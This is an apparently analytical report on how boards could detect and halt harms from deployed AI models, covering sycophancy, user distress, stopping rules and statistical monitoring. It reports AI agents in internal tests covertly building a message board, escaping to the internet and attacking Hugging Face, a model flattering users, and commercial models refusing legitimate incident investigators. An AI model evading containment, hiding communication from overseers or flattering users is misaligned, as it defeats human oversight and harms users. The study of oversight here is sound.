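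Serious incidents are the most natural grounds for a halt, but someone has to define them, and the definition can determine whether anyone outside the company hears about them. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user whose account its misuse scanners had flagged, but didn't tell the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Canadian police later identified the user as the suspect in a shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's policy had required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" before it would contact the police. According to The Next Web (2026), the company has since changed the policy and said the same conversations would now go to the police, but it could change the policy back.

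A board would do better to use near misses to start an investigation than to halt a launch. Near misses are more common than disasters and so give a board more evidence, but a rise in reports may just mean that staff have become better at reporting. If each report could stop a launch, people would also have a reason to keep quiet.

Tests for unauthorised or deceptive behaviour have already stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but conflicting results for its predecessor suggest that the findings depend heavily on who designs the tests.

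A board can use capability scores to act before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) classes both models as High risk in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI released them with the safeguards this rating requires. A board could hold such a release until outsiders had tested the safeguards, but it couldn't determine from a score alone whether users are being harmed.

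### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after releasing it in April 2025. The company's measurements had supported the release, but the update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers had combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

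The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives competing versions to small groups of users and compares the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users preferred the update's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

Some of the testers whose job was to talk to the model and judge its behavior warned that it felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and set up a channel to discuss the problem. But OpenAI's release checks included no sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI did have tests for deception and hallucination, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Its managers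 put good metrics ahead of the testers' unease, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, complaints and internal monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night staff changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began a rollback. It took about 24 hours, so the last users lost the update about five days after the first ones got it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

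The rollback was only partial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned users to a version from late March because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. That version was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just described as too sycophantic.

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over deception, unreliability or personality faults, based on testers' judgment even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

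The promise did not include a threshold. In November 2025 OpenAI released both GPT-5.1 models even though they did slightly worse than their predecessors on its prepared tests of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. In live use, one seemed to do worse and the other did better. OpenAI reported that a voice model, GPT-Live-1, scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for its predecessor, but improved on self-harm. These releases may all have been sensible, but, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders have no threshold to judge them by.

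Daily return was a particularly bad surrogate. OpenAI regarded it as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful, but a rise could also have been a warning. When OpenAI researchers and a team at MIT followed 981 people for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

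The episode also shows a problem with requiring agreed definitions. A vague feeling among testers would fail almost every requirement for an endpoint, yet it was the evidence that turned out to be right. A board could allow for this by requiring stronger evidence for more drastic action. A tester's objection might justify holding the next stage for a few days while independent people try the model, but not withdrawing a product that millions of people use.

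### How many users show signs of distress

In April 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In October it published the estimates below. The last column is each share multiplied by 800 million, the number of weekly users ChatGPT had at about that time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
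|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The suicide row counts users who gave explicit signs of suicidal thoughts, but its messages also include implicit signs.

These seem to be the latest figures. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) contain no new estimate of how many users are in distress. The May update reports progress on OpenAI's own difficult test cases, including a 50% improvement in safe replies during long conversations about suicide and self-harm. By September, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench*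 (2026). If the shares have not changed, at least 700,000 people a week now show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, having outside clinicians review them, and looking for matches in a sample of real use. The company warns that later figures may not be comparable because its methods will change. It also accepts some false positives to catch more of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, the false positives can outnumber the real cases.

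Suppose 500 of a million users are in crisis. A detector finds 400 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, which adds about 1,000 people. The company would report 1,400 cases. If engineers then halved the false flags, the total would drop to 900, a fall of more than a third, although no user was better off.

The estimates could also understate how many people are at risk. Mental-health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a chatbot's constant validation is most dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5–15% of the population. Such people are hard to see in averages. OpenAI says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that under 2% use it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). If the harm falls mostly on that 2%, the average is a poor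 measure of it.

Even a perfect count of distressed users would not show how many people the model had harmed. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of the adults with severe psychological distress who use generative AI turn to it for help with their mental health. A chatbot that became better at helping them might attract more of them and so raise the share of users in distress.

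Counting deaths has a similar problem, because some users would die by suicide whether or not they had a chatbot. Roughly 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year, which would be about 1,700 suicides a week among a billion people. Two cases can be enough to halt Salini and colleagues' much smaller trial, where the investigators will check whether the chatbot was at fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Cases like these can justify an investigation, but a board can't use journalists' discoveries to compare rates of harm between versions.

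A more useful measure is how the model replies to people in distress. The developer controls the replies, and clinicians can judge them without deciding why the person is unwell. OpenAI already does something like this. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of unsatisfactory replies by 65–80% in live use. In a separate comparison on difficult cases, clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o.

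Human judges matter here because OpenAI uses AI models to grade many of its prepared tests. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (2026) compared four AI judges with human experts across 70,000 ratings. The AI judges consistently gave higher marks than the experts did, and their safety ratings were partly unreliable.

### A specimen rule

The rule below covers one harm, unsafe replies to people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The numbers are illustrative.

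| Part | Text of the rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of these conversations that contain an unsafe reply. A reply is unsafe if it gives practical help with self-harm, discourages the person from seeking help, or ignores the signs. |
| Sample | At each stage, the board's statistician draws 2,000 conversations at random from the new version and 2,000 from a fixed reference version. |
| Adjudicator | Two clinicians appointed by the board read each conversation, with names removed, and do not know which version produced it. A third settles disagreements. |
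| Hold the next stage | The new version's share is higher than the reference version's by more than two standard errors, or the clinicians have not finished. |
| Restrict | The new version's share is at least double. Within 24 hours, the developer routes these conversations to the reference version. |
| Withdraw | The developer cannot make the restriction work within a week. All users return to the reference version. |
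| Restart | The repaired version goes first to a group no larger than the one in which it failed. A fresh sample of 4,000 conversations from each version must rule out an excess of more than one percentage point, and outside testers must confirm that the repair works. |

Suppose the reference version gives an unsafe reply in 2% of these conversations, or 40 in the sample. The board would hold the next stage if the new version gave about 60 unsafe replies, and restrict it at 80. If the two versions were equally safe, a false alarm would hold up a given stage about 2.3% of the time, and at least one of three stages about 6.7% of the time. These rates seem tolerable for a step that only delays a launch.

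The rule only works with a large group of users. If 0.15% of users show these signs in a week, a stage needs about 1.3 million people to produce 2,000 conversations from different users. A stage of 100,000 would produce only 150, and the board would be comparing three unsafe replies with perhaps six. OpenAI had this difficulty with GPT-5.1 and warned that its A/B measurements of such conversations had "wide error bars". For earlier stages, a board would have to rely on simulated conversations. At five minutes a conversation, each full review would also take the two clinicians about 670 hours between them, so in practice the board would need a large team working in pairs.

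The 24-hour limit comes from Liu and Liu, who propose that a company suspend the feature involved within a day of a critical event and notify the regulator within three days where the law requires it. An independent safety board would then investigate the root cause. They also insist that a suspension not cut users off from crisis resources. The specimen rule therefore sends people in distress to another version of the model, because an error message could do harm.

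The reference version stays fixed because comparing each update only with the one before it would let declines add up. Four updates in a row, each 20% worse than the last, would double the rate of unsafe replies, and each would probably pass. The reference also has to be good. Using OpenAI's March 2025 version, for instance, would have made a sycophantic model look normal.

### Obeying the letter of the rule

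A developer could meet this rule and still fail the people it should protect, most easily through the detector that flags conversations with signs of suicidal intent. If the company supplies the detector and tunes it to flag only the plainest statements, the sample will contain the cases that the model handles best, even if the board's statistician draws it at random from the flagged conversations. To guard against this, the board would need to run its own detector or have clinicians check some of the conversations that the company's detector did not flag.

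Another way is to train the model to recite a crisis number at the first sign of trouble and then say as little as possible. Few of its replies would count as unsafe, but it would be less useful to someone who needed to talk. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who helped test GPT-5, praised it for giving advice suited to the person's condition instead of just recommending a hotline. Giving the number also does not make the rest of a conversation safe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how ChatGPT suggested a crisis line several times to Adam Raine, a California teenager, while also discouraging him from telling his family what he intended. He died by suicide in April 2025.

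The company could also restrict what the adjudicators see. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a sample of opening exchanges would miss some of the worst replies. The company could also limit the dates covered. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that when outside auditors examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, OpenAI gave them data from only one week of the operation. A board would need the right to choose the dates and read whole conversations, along with the same user's earlier ones.

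The restart condition requires an outside test because a repair can be in place and still fail in use. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that was supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that the alerts can take hours to become active and that most of the tests had probably ended by then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and that none produced a timely alert. The product would have passed a rule that required the company only to install an alert system.

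The developer might also avoid the rule by deciding that a change is too small to count as a new version. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. The model was still called GPT-4o, so a rule that applied only to new models would not have covered the update.

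## Telling whether the AI caused the harm without a control group

When users of an AI model come to harm, a board has to estimate how many would have come to harm anyway. In a trial, the control group provides that estimate. A general release normally has no control group, so a board would need a substitute.

### What randomisation provides

People who take up a new chatbot differ from people who don't. They may be younger, lonelier or more at ease with computers, and any of these could affect how often they come to harm. Statisticians can adjust for the differences they have measured, while random assignment also balances unmeasured ones, on average. Following both groups over the same months controls for changes over time, such as the season or the news.

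*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT in which everyone used a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Without a group that had no chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbots or something else, such as holidays, had caused these changes. They could compare the assigned groups with one another, and found that people given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics.

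With a control group, a board can monitor even a very rare harm. In 1999 a vaccine against rotavirus left the US market because it seemed to cause about one extra case of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, per 10,000 infants. The trials before its approval had not detected this. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how Merck tested a successor on about 70,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo. Whenever a separate committee confirmed a case, the monitoring board looked up which group the infant belonged to and plotted the case against a stopping boundary.

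If the vaccine was harmless, each case was equally likely to come from either group, so the board did not need to know how common the condition normally is. Six cases among vaccinated infants and none in the placebo group would have crossed the boundary. In simulations, these rules stopped trials of a harmless vaccine 6% of the time and trials of the withdrawn vaccine at least 85% of the time. The real trial found a similar risk in both groups.

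### How many users a comparison needs

Suppose a serious event normally happens to 10 in every million people each month, a little above the worldwide suicide rate. A board compares a million people who have a new model with a million who don't, and the model doubles the risk. The board would expect 20 events a month in the first group and 10 in the second. For rare, independent events, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the total, here √30, or about 5.5. The gap of 10 is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, below the 1.96 that investigators usually require when they analyze the data only once.

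With three million people in each group, the board would expect 60 events in one group and 30 in the other. The standard error of the difference is √90, or about 9.5, so the gap of 30 is about 3.2 standard errors. Because actual counts would vary around these averages, a real doubling would pass the test less than half the time with a million people in each group, and nearly nine times in ten with three million.

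Three million people are only 0.3% of a billion users, so the largest developers have enough users for such a comparison. Finding out what happened to those users is harder. Merck's trial staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, whereas a developer usually sees only conversations and does not learn that a user has gone to hospital. A board would have to survey users or get their consent to link accounts to medical records. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li et al., 2025) notes that this information is often late or missing even for medical AI, and cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

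### Substitutes for a control group

Software companies already use random holdouts, which are randomly chosen groups of users who do not get a new release. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes canary tests, which are A/B tests in which the company randomly chooses who gets the new version and counts errors. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that Netflix has used such tests to stop faulty releases automatically.

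Staged release offers an easy way to do the same with an AI model. If more people want access than the next stage can admit, the developer can choose among them by lottery and use those still waiting as the control group. Few would object to a lottery for something scarce. But the control group lasts only until its members are admitted, and some of them will use a rival's model while they wait.

People waiting for a new model usually still have the old one, so the board is comparing two versions. If both do equal harm, the two groups of users will look the same and the new model will appear safe. Drug researchers have this problem when they compare several doses without a placebo. Finding no difference is then usually uninformative, according to the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). But if the old version was acceptable, a board deciding whether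 to let the new one advance mostly needs to know whether it is worse, and comparing the versions can settle that.

A developer can also release a model in some regions before others. When the petition site Change.org introduced an AI writing tool, people in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before people in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares the change in the early countries with the change in Australia over the same weeks, a method called difference-in-differences. If serious events rose from 10 to 20 a month where people had a model, and from 10 to 14 where they didn't, the board would attribute 6 of the 10 additional monthly events to the model.

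This assumes that the regions would otherwise have changed in the same way. A recession or a widely reported suicide in one country could break that assumption, and four countries are too few for such events to average out. Randomizing the order of release across many towns or hospitals helps. Trial designers call this a stepped-wedge design, and Fosset and colleagues suggest it for testing whether a repaired medical AI system still benefits patients.

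A developer that will not deny anyone the model can randomly choose whom to encourage to use it, perhaps by offering a free month. Researchers then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used the model. The comparison is still randomised, but the measured effect is smaller because the offer changes only some people's use. Suppose the offer raises the share of people using the model from 50% to 60%, and using the model doubles a person's risk from 10 to 20 events per million people a month. There would be 16 events a month per million people offered the free month and 15 per million others. To make that gap 1.96 standard errors wide, the board would need about 120 million people in each group, roughly a hundred times as many as if everyone in one group used the model and no one in the other did.

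### Paying people to stop using AI

Little research compares people who use chatbots with people who abstain, according to *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026). In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid users to stop. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, then randomly assigned them to abstain for 14 days or, in the control group, for only one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices.

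Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by 0.1 standard deviations (p = 0.03). This is a small effect, since a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. The 14-day group also met people in person more often. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. There was no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that during the experiment they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

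The study is fairly good evidence that everyday chatbot use makes some people slightly lonelier. However, participants knew how long they had to abstain and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, but adjusting for this gave a similar result. Of those in the 14-day group who finished, 81% abstained fully, so the effect of complete abstention may be larger. The people most dependent on AI, whom a board would worry about most, probably turned down the $40.

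Drug researchers use a similar design, randomised withdrawal, in which some patients stop a treatment they have been taking. The FDA warns that stopping can have effects of its own, so these patients may fare differently than if they had never started.

An experiment of this size cannot detect rare harms. At a rate of 10 serious events per million people a month, a group of 300 would have one about every 28 years. A board also cannot assume that the result applies to other products. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI built to support mental health, users reported levels of positive feelings a third of a standard deviation higher than the control group's after six weeks.

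### Bans and outages

Sometimes a government or a technical failure cuts off access to a model for people who would have kept using it. Because these people did not choose to stop, comparing them with others can be more informative than comparing keen users with people who avoid AI. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and three other European countries. It compared four working days after the ban with four before. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two working days, perhaps because ChatGPT's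 mistakes had been slowing them down. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a "sizable but short-lived decline in output". A board would be unwise to halt a model on evidence whose interpretation can change this much.

Many Italians also got round the ban, and GitHub's AI coding tool remained available. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italian programmers with those in France and Portugal, but warns that the mix of users may differ between countries.

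The American order that suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 allowed a similar comparison. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports that the share of developers' proposed code changes that projects accepted was 1.4 percentage points higher when the developers had Fable 5 (95% confidence interval: −1.4 to +4.3 points). Developers could still use other models during the suspension, so the comparison measures the value of Fable 5 over the alternatives rather than over having no AI.

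Outages are much more common than bans. *AIDA* (2026) lists 5,868 disruptions to AI services and related infrastructure between January 2025 and October 2026. But an outage of a few hours can reveal only effects that stop almost immediately when people lose access, which probably excludes loneliness and delusions. A board also cannot arrange an outage when it needs an answer.

### When the harm reaches non-users

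All these comparisons assume that a model affects only the people who have it. Suppose criminals use a model to run scams that reach users and non-users alike. If serious events doubled in both groups, the board would see 20 events in each and conclude that the model is harmless. If the increase among non-users were half as large, the board would see 20 events against 15 and underestimate the harm by half. It would also need more than five million people in each group for that gap to reach 1.96 standard errors.

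A model can also affect non-users by changing what users do. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite research showing that as ChatGPT spread, people made less use of Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions. Programmers who never used ChatGPT therefore lost some of the help they relied on. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the friends participants turned to may also have become less lonely. If those friends had been in the control group, the measured effect would have been too small.

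*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends randomising groups of people who affect one another, for example by giving a model to whole classes instead of individual pupils. This reduces spillover between groups but requires many more people. A thousand pupils in ten schools may provide little more information than ten separate observations, because pupils at the same school have much in common. People in control groups can also use AI without permission, as the guidelines note, and developers can update a model during a study.

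No group can serve as a control for a harm that can cross any border. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have reached a server in any region, including one where nobody had the model. OpenAI identified them by investigating the attack, without comparing attack rates between groups. The FDA accepts that researchers can sometimes do without a concurrent control group when an effect is dramatic, follows treatment quickly and is unlikely to have happened by itself. A cyberattack that investigators can trace to a model meets these conditions, but a rise in suicides from 10 to 20 a month does not.

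### Monitoring that allows constant looking

A rollout produces data every hour, and a board with access to the data would want to check them often. Repeated checks cause false alarms, but the board could avoid these without fixing a schedule in advance by using an e-value, a measure of evidence that stays valid however often anyone checks it.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model is harmful, at odds that are fair if it is harmless. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long the game lasts. A board can therefore check the winnings every hour and halt the rollout when they reach $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

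To test whether a model has doubled the rate of some event, let N be the number of events so far and B the number expected at the baseline rate. The winnings, E, are the probability of seeing N events if the rate has doubled, divided by the probability if it has not. For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution gives:

E = [(2B)^N × e^(−2B) / N!] ÷ [B^N × e^(−B) / N!] = 2^N × e^(−B)

Each event doubles E. As time passes without an event, B grows and E shrinks. The statistician Abraham Wald based a sequential test on this ratio. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* recommends considering the test for monitoring suspected side effects of drugs.

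With a million users and a baseline of 10 events a month, B is 10 at the end of the first month. If 20 events have occurred by then, E is 2^20 × e^(−10), or about 48, and the board halts the rollout. If 18 have occurred, E is about 12, and the board continues monitoring. The earlier comparison of 20 events with 10 fell short of the usual threshold because both counts were subject to chance. Here the board treats the baseline as known exactly, so the same 20 events are much stronger evidence.

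E-values allow looks at any time, but they can be less likely to detect a real effect than a method designed for a fixed schedule. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) reports that in a simulated trial with 20 scheduled looks, e-values detected a real effect 72% of the time, compared with 86% for a conventional method designed for that schedule. In simulations of continuous monitoring, e-values did better.

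### When the baseline is wrong

The 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the baseline is right. The table shows four cases in which the board assumes a baseline of 10 events a month.

| True monthly rate without the model | Monthly rate with the model | Factor by which E changes in an average month | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | The rollout continues, correctly |
| 10 | 20 | 48 | The board halts a harmful model within about a month |
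| 15 | 15 | 1.5 | The board halts a harmless model in about eight months |
| 5 | 10 | 0.05 | The board misses a doubling |

In the third case, E grows by about half each month on average, and at that rate it passes 20 in the eighth month. A run of bad luck could trigger the halt much sooner, and collecting more data only makes a false alarm more likely. With a smaller error, where the true rate is 12, the upper limit on the chance of a false alarm still rises from 5% to about 21%.

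A board could easily misjudge how many events to expect. It might take its baseline from the general population when the model attracts people who are already unwell, or from last year's users when this year's are different. A change of detector could also shift the count, as with OpenAI's estimates of distress. If the number of users grows by half, the expected number of events also rises from 10 to 15, but a board can easily correct for that.

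Vaccine researchers have measured how often comparisons with historical rates raise false alarms. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2021) examined 93 health problems that the vaccines could not plausibly cause, comparing how often they occurred after vaccination with how often they had occurred in the general population a year earlier. The simplest comparisons wrongly flagged between 30% and 100% of the problems, depending on the vaccine and the database. After adjustment for age and sex, 12 of 13 analyses still flagged at least 40%. Using the unrelated problems to estimate and remove the bias greatly reduced false alarms, but the method then missed more of the harms the researchers had simulated.

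Changes in record-keeping can have the same effect. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early test of an American monitoring system in which an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than a newer one, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. The researchers found that recorded seizure rates had changed over time, probably because the sites were collecting more data. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests also assume earlier counts stay the same. A developer that reclassified old conversations would break that assumption.

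With a control group, the board doesn't need to estimate the normal rate of events. If the groups are equal in size and the model is harmless, each new event has a 1/2 chance of coming from the model's users. If the model doubles the risk, the chance is 2/3. The board therefore multiplies E by 4/3 for each event among users and by 2/3 for each event in the control group. If both groups have 15 events in a month, E falls to about 0.17 and there is no false alarm. If users have 20 events and the control group has 10, E reaches about 5.5 after one month and passes 20 during the second. Detecting the doubling this way takes about a month longer than it does with an estimated baseline.

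A board with only a historical baseline could use E as an alarm and require better evidence before withdrawing a model. Fosset and colleagues, writing about medical AI, also treat monitoring patients' outcomes without a comparison group as a warning that cannot establish cause. In their scheme, a result beyond a preset threshold leads first to a pause or rollback for the affected patients, and then to a formal trial if the cause is in doubt. The board of a staged release could hold the next stage when E reaches 20, admit a few million of the waiting users by lottery, and compare them with those still waiting. That would expose more people to a suspect model, so the board might prefer to move a random half of the existing users back to the old version.

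## How long harm takes to show

A board can compare two groups of users only after the harm has begun and someone has recorded it. Detection lag is the time from when a harm starts to when someone who can act recognizes it. The board also has to count the time before the harm starts and the time a halt takes to work, because people keep using the model throughout.

| Step | What happens | Can a board shorten the wait for it? |
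|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People start using the model | The clock starts here |
| Onset | The harm begins | No, this depends on the harm |
| First visible sign | Something measurable changes | Often, by measuring the right thing from the start |
| Report | Whoever saw the sign tells someone else | Yes, by setting a deadline |
| Recognition | Someone able to act understands the sign | Yes, by sending all reports to one place |
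| Decision | That person orders a halt or decides against one | Yes, with a stopping rule |
| Effect of the halt | People stop using the model | Partly, if the developer has prepared for it |

OpenAI completed all seven steps in about five days for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. It could act that fast because the fault was easier to see than most harms, and users noticed it at once and complained in public.

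### From May to July at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents did their damage within days in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI needed about eight weeks to understand the first signs.

OpenAI was training and testing the agents internally, and most of them were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's timeline starts on 12 May, when an agent left a note for others on an internal server. The agents gradually turned the server into a message board, and on 26 May one of them reached the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both the messaging and the internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know that the message board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered.

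On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

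They then got into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates this to 9 July, while OpenAI's timeline has them running code there on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion the following week and announced it on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents had attacked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used a language model to pick out the important security alerts, and also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

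According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day, unaware of its own part in it. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own network and begin stopping the tests. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

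Hugging Face recognised the problem sooner than OpenAI, despite having much less information. One likely reason is that any stranger running code on Hugging Face's servers was plainly an intruder, while OpenAI's staff were watching agents they had told to break into things, so they could more easily dismiss odd behaviour. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests.

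In Perez's survey of AI incidents, harmful AI agents went unstopped mostly for lack of technical means, and informational, economic and societal harms mostly for lack of legal authority. On 27 June OpenAI had the authority to stop the test and, as far as anyone knows, the means, but its staff did not understand what they were seeing. The company has since conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

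A written rule might have helped where a board that met twice a year would not have. The rule could have required that if any agent reached the internet from a sealed test, the tests would stop until someone outside the team had explained how. The team's observation in late May would have triggered it about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. However, the rule might have stopped tests often. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The rule would also have needed someone to receive the report, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier escapes.

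### Loss of skill

Colonoscopy is useful for studying slow harm because hospitals already record how often doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools that mark suspicious spots on the screen help doctors find more adenomas, but doctors who get used to such a tool may become worse at finding them without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

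The last of these colonoscopies took place on 9 March 2022, less than four months after the first centre switched on its tool. A board monitoring the detection rate could have seen the fall then, but the paper did not appear until August 2025, almost three and a half years later. Most of the delay therefore came after the fall could first be seen, in steps that a board can shorten.

It is less clear whether the board should have acted in March 2022. The fall is about 2.6 standard errors, which passes the usual test for statistical significance but falls short of the three that the RESTART trial's board uses as a guide. Doctors still found about as many advanced adenomas, which matter most. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a comparison of autumn with winter can also reflect other changes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no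 other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily produce. The Polish and Norwegian studies used different tools and counted different growths, and their margins of error overlap, so a modest loss of skill would be consistent with both. Anyone who halted a rollout because of the Polish result alone would have waited four more years for the Norwegian one.

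The Polish researchers could see a change only because the centres switched the tool off on some days. At a hospital that used AI for every patient, nobody would notice a loss of skill until the system failed. A board worried about skills therefore has to arrange regular work without AI from the start.

### Emotional dependence

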